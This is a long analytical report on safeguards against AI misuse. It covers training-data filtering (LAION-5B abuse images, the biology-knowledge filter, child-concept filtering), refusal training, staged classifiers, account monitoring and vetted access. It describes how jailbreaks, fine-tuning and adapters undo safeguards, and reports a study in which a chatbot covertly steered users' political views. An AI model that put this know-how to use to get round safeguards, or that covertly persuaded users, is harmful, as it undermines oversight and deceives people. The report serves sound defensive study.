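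Video models are also split between hosted ones, such as Google's Veo, OpenAI's Sora and Runway's models, and ones with open weights, such as Alibaba's Wan 2.x, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video. Black Forest Labs uses both approaches for its FLUX.2 image generators. Developers of speech models have published weights even for models that can clone voices, as Kyutai did. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists fifteen notable open releases across six types of data between mid-June and mid-July, ranging from a voice model with 556 million weights to a model with 952 billion that handles several types of data.

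Commercial interests explain how developers release their models better than concern about misuse does. The companies with the strongest models earn money by selling access to them, and companies that are behind can attract users by giving the weights away. If developers chose mainly by the risk of misuse, they would probably hesitate more over voice cloning than over many kinds of text.

### The case for openness and the replies

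Supporters of open weights argue that they allow better research. A scientist with a copy of the weights can examine the model closely and repeat an experiment on the same version years later. Hosted models change, sometimes for good reasons. OpenAI's constant updates made DALL-E 2 safer, for example, but such updates also make results harder to reproduce. A developer could meet much of this need by keeping old versions available to vetted researchers, but they would then depend on the permission of the company whose product they were testing.

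Open weights also spread power beyond a few rich companies. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Hugging Face (2026) reports that industry's share of open development fell from around 70 percent before 2022 to about 37 percent in 2025. But more people are free to adapt models than have the means to build them. According to theCUBE Research, 1.5 percent of the models in public repositories account for 99.2 percent of downloads, and users of open models can still depend on one company's chips or cloud service.

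A third argument is that withholding weights achieves little if another developer will publish a similar model three months later. This argument has some force for text, given Raschka's figures. Still, three months is long enough to repair software flaws that a new model can find, or to warn banks about a new kind of fraud. The delay does much less for someone whose photographs are already online. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

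Toh and Jain propose a compromise that restricts access more tightly as models become more capable. Small models for learning would have open weights, more capable ones would require registration, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable, through monitored interfaces. This would preserve many of the benefits, since a broadcaster's speech model or a crop-disease app doesn't need the most powerful system available. Their criteria include the computing power used in training, benchmark scores, autonomy and the consequences of use in fields such as defence and biological design. These criteria suit large text models better than speech models. Pocket TTS can clone voices, but it could easily end up in the most open tier because it is tiny, has no autonomy and belongs to none of the high-risk fields they list.

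## Choosing and filtering the training data

Developers choose training data long before they decide how to release the model. Filtering that data still has an effect after the weights are released, but people can teach the model what was filtered out, which is much easier for some types of data than for others.

### Where the data comes from

Developers can scrape data from the web, license it from its owners, record it with the participants' consent or generate it with a simulator. Scraping gives the widest range of examples at the lowest price. A scraped image collection contains nearly everything that people post, including pornography, private photographs and evidence of crimes, and a model trained on it can generate most of these. Stock-photo agencies check pictures before selling them, so a model trained only on an agency's catalogue would learn from little explicit material, though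 it could still depict children, nurses and politicians.

When developers record people with their consent, they know who is in the data and what each person agreed to. But a model can learn a general skill from these recordings and apply it to other people, so a speech model trained on paid actors may still be able to copy a stranger's voice. Simulated data contains only what developers build into the simulator. This keeps out personal records, which are a particular concern with time series, but a model trained on it misses whatever the simulator leaves out.

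Large general-purpose models need billions of examples, so their developers usually start with scraped data and try to remove what they don't want.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a collection of about 5.85 billion links to images, each paired with a caption. LAION, the non-profit that published it in 2022, took the links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each entry has a score that estimates how likely the image is to be sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work. To train a model on the collection, developers have to download the images from the links, as the developers of Stable Diffusion did with parts of it.

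LAION had tried to remove illegal material before publication, using software to compare what each picture showed with a list of unwanted terms. In an interview for *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, gave "underaged" as an example of a poorly chosen term. It is a legal category, which the software had little chance of recognising in a picture. Thiel said that LAION could have removed every known abuse image if it had worked with a child-safety organisation from the start.

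In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the collection for child sexual abuse material. The main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images. It accepted about five requests a second, so checking every link would have taken some 37 years. Thiel therefore began with the entries that LAION had rated most likely to be unsuitable. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is legally allowed to view such images, confirmed the matches. Thiel then searched for entries similar to the confirmed ones and used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to find images that nobody had reported before.

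404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. About 30 percent of the links Thiel checked were already dead, and Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the search had found. LAION (2024) later compared the collection with 16.2 million digital fingerprints of known abuse images and links, plus another list from Thiel. It found 2,236 matches, or about one entry in 2.6 million, and argued that this refuted claims of many thousands. But its method could find only exact copies of files that someone had already identified, so the collection may contain more abuse images than that.

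LAION withdrew the collection in December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links to abuse images, anyone could have found them by comparing the old and new versions. It instead removed 65 million entries from one edition and 176 million from a stricter one, which hid those links among millions of harmless ones.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the Stanford report recommended withdrawing such models where feasible, and that Runway, a partner of Stability AI, had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Thiel suspected that other companies' models had the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders could check LAION-5B only because LAION had published it.

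### How a filter works

A thorough filter usually has several steps, and the cheapest come first.

**Blocked sites.** The developer skips websites known for unwanted material. This takes almost no effort, but it misses such material when it is posted on ordinary sites.

**Known files.** The developer computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for each file and compares it with a list of hashes of known files. Changing a single pixel completely changes a cryptographic hash, but a perceptual hash, such as the one PhotoDNA uses, stays similar when someone resizes or slightly alters the picture. Child-protection organisations can share hashes with developers who may not lawfully hold the images, so LAION did not have to open any suspect links. Matching produces few false alarms, but it cannot find material that is not already on the list.

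**Classifier.** For everything that remains, a classifier estimates how likely each item is to be unwanted, typically as a number between 0 and 1.

**Threshold.** The developer chooses the score above which to remove an item. For the milder edition of Re-LAION-5B, LAION removed entries that scored above 0.95 and also had suspicious words in their text, about 1.1 percent of the collection. For the stricter edition, it lowered the threshold to 0.45 to remove most sexual content, and removed about 3 percent. Most of the abuse images that Thiel found scored above 0.95, but 92 scored lower. Without the list of known files, the higher threshold would have missed those 92.

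Even an accurate filter misses many unwanted images in a very large collection. If 200,000 of 2 billion images are unwanted, a filter that catches 99 percent of them removes 198,000 and leaves 2,000. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other images, it discards about 20 million harmless ones, or roughly 100 for every unwanted image it removes. Lowering the threshold for flagging an image would leave fewer unwanted images but remove more harmless ones.

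A second filter that caught 99 percent of the remainder would leave only 20 pictures, if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. In practice the mistakes overlap, because dark or blurred pictures are difficult for any classifier.

How much the remaining 2,000 matter depends on why the developer wants to remove them. If they show real child abuse, each one is illegal and harms the child again. If the aim is to stop the model from learning an ability, their importance depends mainly on how many examples the model needs to learn it.

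### Removing dangerous knowledge from text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a text model would remain ignorant of biology relevant to weapons if it had never read about it. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless knowledge. The original questions were too easy to guess, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also made a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

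The filter began with a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the main training collection, passed without further checks. A classifier could then examine the rest and return harmless documents to the collection. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

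The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the main collection and 9.4 percent of a smaller, higher-quality one they used at the end of training. A milder version used the classifier on the smaller collection, and so removed only 5 percent of it.

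On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. After 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights), the models still substantially resisted relearning it. Other researchers have consistently undone earlier defences, which alter a finished model, within several hundred steps.

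One such defence, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. It soon failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, much as a business might innocently fine-tune a model on its own documents. The same fine-tuning did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

Ten thousand steps is a small number in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone who can run it for that long can probably run it for a week. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding good text to train on would be harder. The WMDP materials cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they contain only fairly harmless knowledge.

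The filter did not stop the models from using information in a prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then gave their own models each question with the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about text on an unfamiliar subject. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract. They point out that someone who can already find the right paper gains little from a model that repeats it. A more capable model could offer more, for example by explaining several papers together, but this test did not measure that.

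O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering is a promising but incomplete layer of protection for open models. A filtered model can still use sensitive knowledge supplied in its prompt, so the developer of a hosted model could keep that knowledge in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users. The models tested were small and performed worse than others of their size, and a stronger model might work out more from the biology left in the training data.

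How well filtering works also seems to depend on what the developer removes. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained without toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that a model needs precise facts to help with virology but no special knowledge to be abusive. Some developers of biological models also filter their training data, leaving out the sequences of dangerous viruses.

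### Concept composition in images

An image generator trained on pictures of red cars and blue teapots can usually draw a red teapot. This ability to combine things that appeared only separately in training is called concept composition, and image generators would be of little use without it. It also means that removing abuse images from the training data is not enough to prevent a model from generating them. In a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), Thorn rates Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a particularly high risk partly because it was trained on explicit pictures of adults alongside ordinary pictures of children. To prevent a model from combining the two, a developer has to remove at least one of them from the training data.

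Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the effect of removing pictures of children from a model's training data. They chose to filter out children rather than sexual conduct because "under 18" is easier to define. Since the law forbids generating abuse material even for a test, they used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in. They removed pictures of children, kept pictures of glasses, and checked whether the model could still generate a child wearing glasses.

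The researchers first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in images, including drawings and images that show only part of a body. The best one found 94 percent of the images with children in one dataset, but it also flagged 35 percent of those without. Children are far more common online than the unwanted images in the earlier example. If 7 percent of 2 billion images show a child, the same share as in that dataset, a detector that finds 94 percent of them still misses more than 8 million.

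The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets, one with 2.3 million pictures and one with 34 million, and asked people to judge the results. They measured difficulty by the number of attempts a user would need to get the intended picture. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 23 percent, for example, a user needs 12 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

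The model trained on the smaller filtered dataset needed 12 attempts, and the one trained on the larger needed 9. When the researchers used software to improve the wording of their requests, the numbers fell to 9 and 7. The larger dataset probably made the task easier because the filter had missed about 519,000 pictures of children in it, compared with roughly 10,000 in the smaller one. Filtering had some effect, since the children in the pictures looked about 15 years old on average rather than 7 or 8.

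A short round of fine-tuning on pictures of children removed most of the remaining difficulty. The filtered model trained on the smaller dataset then needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the one trained on the larger dataset needed no extra attempts. Filtering also made no significant difference once the researchers had adapted a model to a particular child's face.

Better detectors would not prevent fine-tuning from adding filtered content back into a model. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues used Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. They could not get the model to draw it with any written description. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of the character, 87 of 100 outputs showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

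Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters for removing children from training data offer limited protection to hosted models and none to open ones. The Sprigatito test is somewhat encouraging for hosted models, because requests alone never produced the missing character. A company that filtered very thoroughly and did not let customers fine-tune its model might get much better results. Images of children in glasses are also simpler than abuse material, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may not be equally able to produce both.

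Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied how many examples a model needs to combine features that never appear together in its training data. They trained small models on 4,000 pictures of blond people without glasses, plus a varying number of pictures of people with glasses and hair of another colour. With 750 pictures of people with glasses, about 0.1 percent of the models' outputs showed a blond person wearing glasses, and with 1,000 pictures 1.5 percent did.

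These percentages are for images generated without steering the models. In a similar test with black hair, the researchers used a generation method that steered the models towards the combination. It appeared in 9 percent of outputs when the training data included only 64 pictures of glasses, and in 27 percent when it included 250. Someone who wants a forbidden image will also steer the model, so the higher figures are the better guide to misuse.

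Kale and colleagues infer that incomplete filtering may work, but only if it leaves very few examples. The 2,000 images left over in the earlier calculation could be plenty for a model to learn from, or far too few. In the experiment, 64 pictures made up more than 1 percent of the training data, whereas 2,000 in 2 billion is one in a million. The researchers also do not yet know how the threshold changes with larger models.

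The developer of a hosted model can back up an imperfect filter by checking requests and outputs. Open models lack that second safeguard, and Kale and colleagues consider it imperative to find ways to make them resist harmful fine-tuning.

### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Experiments can establish what a determined person can do with a filtered model, while Civitai, a website where hobbyists share altered versions of image generators, provides evidence of what large numbers of people did. Stability AI released the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion between August and October 2022, with little filtering of the training data. For version 2.0, released that November, the company used LAION's score to remove adult content. Users complained, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* infers that the company returned to training on sexual content with SDXL, released in July 2023, although SDXL's technical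 report gives no details.

The table uses that paper's counts from Civitai. The figures for other models are estimates calculated from the ratios it reports.

| Version | Adult content filtered out? | Models tagged as sexual | Other models | Results of three sexual search terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Barely | 37,075 | about 76,000 | more than 179,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Yes | 186 | about 930 | 128 |
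| SDXL | Apparently not | 19,015 | about 28,000 | more than 300,000 |

There were about 200 times as many sexual models for 1.x as for 2.x, but this overstates the effect of filtering. There were also about 80 times as many ordinary models for 1.x, so most of the difference reflects how little people used 2.x for anything. The shares of models that were sexual still differed, but much less, at about 17 percent for 2.x, 33 percent for 1.x and 41 percent for SDXL.

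People had several reasons to abandon the 2.x versions. Stability AI had also changed the part of the system that interprets prompts, and users found the new model poor at celebrities and artists' styles as well as nudity. They could stay with 1.x, which was free and already had thousands of add-ons. The filter probably drove some of them away, including people who also made ordinary pictures. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned 2.0 "because it can not generate any NSFW [not safe for work] content". If many users felt the same way, some of the fall in ordinary models was also due to the filter.

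The counts can't separate these causes. That would require comparing two releases that differed only in their training data. The counts also include sexual content of every kind, much of it lawful, and don't show how many models were used to make images of real people without their consent.

A developer's statement that it filtered its data is not enough to predict that the filtering will work. Alibaba reported in one sentence that it had filtered inappropriate content out of the training data for its video model Wan 2.1, but the Wan 2.x models became the most popular open video generators for sexual content. The filter may have been weak, or users may have restored what it removed. *Video Deepfake Abuse* could not determine which, because Alibaba published no details and did not answer questions.

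### Making misuse impossible and making it rarer

Creţu and colleagues quickly undid an image filter, while the text filter of O'Brien and colleagues withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. One likely reason is that the models had to learn different kinds of things. An image generator that has never seen Sprigatito can already draw eyes, fur and cats, so a few hundred pictures are enough to teach it how to combine them. Expert biology consists of many separate facts, and learning one does not teach the model the others. Suitable pictures are also free and plentiful, while good technical text is scarce and expensive. Filters are therefore likely to withstand fine-tuning for longer when they remove specialised knowledge than when they remove a visual concept.

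The image experiments and the Civitai record conflict because they concern different users. Creţu and colleagues asked whether a determined person could get the image. That is a reasonable standard for child abuse material, since offenders already break the law, help one another and may be willing to wait days for a result. The Civitai figures reflect what thousands of hobbyists thought worth their time. A filter that fails to stop a determined offender can still deter many casual users, who will not collect pictures and fine-tune a model when another one already does what they want.

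However, a single filter can achieve less when other models are available. People who gave up on Stable Diffusion 2.x could keep making the same images with 1.x, so the figure of 186 does not show how much misuse the filter prevented overall. If every good image generator had a similar filter, more people would have a reason to undo one. Only one of them would need the skill to do it, because that person could share an adapter with everyone else. How common misuse became would then depend much more on the websites that distribute adapters.

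Filtering is still worthwhile for an open image model, because it adds a step before misuse and the developer's other safeguards are easier to remove. But the developer should not claim that the model is unable to produce the material that was filtered out. That claim could be much closer to true for a hosted model that users cannot fine-tune, if the filter left very few examples.

### What filtering costs

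Filtering also removes things that honest users want. Creţu and colleagues give the extreme example of an earlier model trained without any pictures of people. They could not get it to draw a person at all, so the filtering prevented ordinary portraits as well as sexual deepfakes. A model trained without pictures of children is less restricted, but it is still a poor tool for illustrating a school textbook.

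Some of the losses are harder to predict. After Creţu and colleagues removed children from the larger dataset, their model was worse at generating playgrounds, probably because most of the playground pictures had children in them. It also made mothers look older and more often produced paintings when asked for a woman. A standard measure of image quality mostly showed no significant change, so a developer relying on it could easily miss these effects.

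A more selective detector raised fewer false alarms but did not solve the problem. The model trained on the larger dataset no longer made mothers look older, but the model trained on the smaller dataset now produced fewer playgrounds. Larger collections would leave more pictures of playgrounds after filtering, but they would not necessarily correct the bias in how a model depicts mothers, because the filter would still remove some kinds of picture more often than others.

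O'Brien and colleagues found no comparable loss in text, but their strictest filter discarded about one document in twelve, and they acknowledge that this could have effects their tests did not detect. A medical student may need some of the virology that the filter is meant to keep from an attacker. A hosted service can give that student access to a separate database, but the user of an open model has to find the papers and put them in the prompt.

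Images also take more computation to filter than text. O'Brien and colleagues processed their whole text collection in about a day and a half on 80 chips, because a simple word search cleared most of the documents. Creţu and colleagues needed eight chips for nine days to check 34 million images, and at that rate 2 billion would take the same chips about 17 months. A large company could use more chips, but a small research group might have to use a detector that needs less computation and misses more.

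## Text and code models

Most misuse of text models requires only ordinary skills, such as programming or writing a polite email. Developers can filter a specialized subject like virology out of the training data, but they cannot filter out these ordinary skills without ruining the model. Developers of hosted models therefore rely mainly on safeguards that operate while someone is using the model.

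### What people misuse text models for

Fraudsters use text models to write to victims, often in languages the fraudsters don't speak. People who run influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion, use the models to write posts and articles. Other users ask for code to break into computers or for technical advice on weapons. The purpose is clear when someone asks how to make a nerve agent, but not in most of the other requests.

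OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a meaningful share of the activity the company investigates falls in a "gray zone" of tasks that could be either innocent or abusive, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. Propaganda was hard to recognise even before AI. In a talk on OpenAI's forum, the investigator Ben Nimmo recalled a Russian troll farm whose staff posed as Americans. Most of their posts neither made false claims nor were particularly hateful.

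OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes a similar case, in which users asked ChatGPT for comments that blamed data centres for rising electricity costs. A worried customer could have written the same comments, but accounts that were probably fake posted these, with links to genuine news stories.

Code models also have abilities that can help both attackers and defenders. Forkast, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without human guidance, find unknown security flaws and develop exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws). A company's security staff need to find flaws to repair their software, and they sometimes need an exploit to prove that a flaw is real.

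### Seven invented writers

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned Russian and Iranian accounts that used ChatGPT for influence operations. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Iranian users invented seven authors and placed almost 100 articles in small outlets around the world. OpenAI thought these users were probably working for hire, but could not identify the company behind them.

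Although the articles' authors were fabricated, many of the articles were commentary on real events, not the fabricated news stories that Abdiaziz Ahmed (2026) calls them in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) describes their arguments as often nuanced. One article criticised an Israeli minister but also expressed support for Israel's security. The users wrote to ChatGPT in Persian, asking it to polish English articles, adapt them to each publication's requirements and draft messages to editors, all of which an honest freelancer in Tehran might also request.

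The Middle East Monitor, which has nearly two million Facebook followers, published at least 21 of the articles under four false names. Its editors could have asked for a video call or proof of identity, neither of which depends on recognising AI-written text. The American site Daily Kos carried others in a community section that its staff do not review before publication.

OpenAI found that campaigns that placed articles in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts. Reach also varied widely within a campaign. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that some AI-generated posts had received tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch almost none. Neither views nor published articles are evidence that anyone changed their mind.

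### How well AI persuades people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The debaters shifted these ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

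AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI raised it by 21.

Much of AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants were poor at spotting false claims. A safeguard that blocked only false statements would therefore leave much of AI's persuasive power intact.

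Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had all agreed to a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

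The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 percent of the group never saw a mention. This low exposure explains only part of the difference between the covert chatbot and the open conversation. On a broader scale of attitudes, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations across the whole group. If all of it came from the 60 percent who saw a mention, the effect on them was about 0.057, a sixth of the 0.36 from the open conversation. A passing remark is also a much weaker argument than a conversation devoted to the subject.

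Velez and colleagues' results are most reassuring about companies that want to secretly steer their own users. Someone with a network of fake accounts can raise any subject immediately, but has to find strangers willing to discuss it at length. The median conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted 14 minutes, but they doubt that conversations this long are easy to get when participants aren't paid. The Iranian users avoided this problem by reaching the audiences of existing publications.

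### Refusal training

Developers begin with refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. They fine-tune it on examples of suitable responses to such requests, or have people or another model score its answers and reward the better ones. The model learns to decline requests that resemble the harmful ones in training, but Clifford points out in *Preventing AI Misuse* that it may also learn to refuse some harmless ones. Clifford was writing about GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to break its rules 82 percent less often. Within 24 hours of its release, people had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

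Refusal training still varies between developers. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that nearly all refusals by xAI's Grok 4.6 came from the model itself, while the other models it tested relied mostly on separate moderation systems. In response to questions about virus engineering, Grok would help deactivate a virus but not redesign it.

The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, gives one reason to add separate safeguard systems to a model. Without them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. On SecureBio's test of biology safeguards, the best models combine their own refusals with separate systems and refuse more than 90 percent of high-risk requests, though someone who makes a hundred such requests could still get several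 answers.

In 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, where Ahmed works, gave six chatbots false claims about elections, such as that voting machines were rigged. All six consistently declined to endorse the claims. But a chatbot that won't endorse false claims may still help a propagandist polish an article that contains none.

### Classifiers and the screening arithmetic

The developer of a hosted model can also use a classifier to check each request and answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the classifiers that Anthropic uses against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company lists what is allowed and forbidden in a document it calls a constitution, generates artificial conversations of both kinds, and trains a classifier to tell them apart.

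An earlier version checked requests and answers separately, so attackers could disguise each to look harmless on its own. The newer version checks them together, including while the model is still writing. Disguises can also make the model less useful to an attacker. In Anthropic's tests, one disguise lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74 percent to 49 percent, and another lowered it to 32 percent.

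Abusive requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can flag mostly innocent ones, a problem that better training only partly solves. Suppose a service receives 1 million requests and 1,000 are abusive. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the abusive requests finds 950 and misses 50. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,000, it flags 9,990 innocent requests, and fewer than 9 percent of its 10,940 flags are correct.

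If a share *p* of requests are abusive, and the classifier catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of its flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With only 100 abusive requests in the million, less than 1 percent of the same classifier's flags would be correct. This problem is worst for weapons, because very few people ask for help building one.

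Developers can do better by running a check that uses little compute before one that uses more. Suppose the first check catches 98 percent of abusive requests and flags 5 percent of innocent ones. It passes the 50,930 flagged requests to the original classifier, which makes the final decision. The table assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes.

| Of 1 million requests | One classifier | Cheap check, then the same classifier |
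|---|---|---|
| Requests the costly classifier reads | 1,000,000 | 50,930 |
| Abusive requests caught | 950 | 931 |
| Abusive requests missed | 50 | 69 |
| Innocent requests flagged | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.7% | 65% |

The sequence misses 19 more abusive requests but wrongly flags about 9,500 fewer harmless ones. The real reduction in false flags is smaller, because some harmless requests, such as a virologist's honest question, trigger both checks. If the second classifier takes 100 times as much computing as the first check, total computing falls by about 94 percent. The company could use some of that saving to run a better classifier in the second step.

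Anthropic's low-compute check is a linear probe, which multiplies the numbers the model computes while writing by learned weights and adds them up. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. During training, the researchers averaged its score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not raise an alarm. If the score gets too high, the system runs a separate classifier on the conversation and combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between the judgements of the probe and the separate classifier than between those of two separate classifiers.

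In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second step. The system flagged 0.05 percent of all queries for refusal, compared with 0.38 percent for a system that Anthropic described in 2025. Both refusal rates include correctly flagged queries, so they are upper limits on the share of all queries flagged by mistake. They don't measure how many abusive queries got through.

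To estimate that, Anthropic paid people to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, meaning one that extracts detailed answers to all eight test questions. One discovery is too few to give a reliable rate. Experts outside the reward programme had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using considerable effort and automated tools.

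OpenAI also checks in stages. According to a summary of the GPT-5.6 system card by NeuralTrust, an AI security company, one set of classifiers monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another check decides whether to continue. A separate, fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a model trained to reason about safety examines them. Because the classifier selects by subject, the second model examines many innocent students' conversations, but an attacker has to hide the whole subject to avoid it. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Both companies have since released newer models, whose error rates may differ.

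These systems work best on subjects that few people need to discuss in detail. Lowering the threshold for fraudulent invoices would mostly add false alarms.

### Account monitoring

A developer learns more from an account's history than from a single request. Suppose a developer runs 20 requests from each user through the classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent requests. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, about one innocent user in 1,000 will get three or more flags, while someone who sends 20 abusive requests will get about 19 flags. Clifford describes the usual responses as a warning, a temporary limit on access or a ban.

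Monitoring can also catch people whose individual requests look harmless. One request to polish an article is ordinary, but an account is much more suspicious if it writes in Persian, hides its location and produces biographies for several imaginary Americans. In the Russian case that OpenAI announced in October 2026, the users mostly used ChatGPT to save time writing reports to their superiors. Those reports described the operations, which helped OpenAI catch the users. The reports also claimed credit for events the users had not caused, so OpenAI had to check them against other evidence.

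But monitoring often catches misuse only after it has done some harm. The Iranian activity dated back to July 2025, 15 months before OpenAI's announcement, and the articles had already appeared. The Daily Kos posts were still online when NPR reported on the case. A banned user can also open another account or switch to a different model. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a different group of Russian accounts, which were promoting a supposed expert institute (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

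Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, since the developer has to keep and analyse their conversations. Clifford suggests reporting broad patterns of misuse without having staff read individual conversations. That would help a company spot a new kind of scam, but investigators would probably still need to read an account's messages to tell a propagandist from a freelancer.

### Vetted access for specialists

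The innocent users a classifier wrongly flags are mostly people whose work resembles misuse, such as virologists and security researchers. The example of 20 requests assumed instead that these mistakes were spread evenly. A virologist might be flagged three times in one morning. A developer can loosen the filters for everyone, keep them as they are and frustrate the specialists, or identify the specialists and give them different access.

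In June 2026, OpenAI limited access to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training for biology and drug discovery. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), only qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners can use the model, and their organisations must have strong security and governance.

Vetting specialists also makes the classifiers for everyone else more accurate. If half of the 9,990 false alarms in the earlier example came from specialists who moved to a separate service, the share of correct flags would rise from about 9 to 16 percent. With fewer false alarms, the developer could set a stricter threshold for the public. However, the developer still has to monitor the specialists' accounts, because a vetted scientist could misuse the model or have a password stolen by someone who will. Students and independent researchers may also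 struggle to qualify.

In cybersecurity, strict vetting could leave many defenders without help, because every organisation with a website has something to protect. OpenAI argued for broad access to GPT-5.6 because the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. Its safeguards were meant to make large-scale attacks harder without obstructing everyday security work. It added that this advantage for defenders might shrink as models improved. GPT-6 Astra's ability to develop exploits on its own weakens the case for giving everyone the same access.

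### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm

Once a model's weights are public, refusal training is the only one of these safeguards that remains, and people can undo it. OpenAI therefore tried to estimate how dangerous others could make its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which used the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

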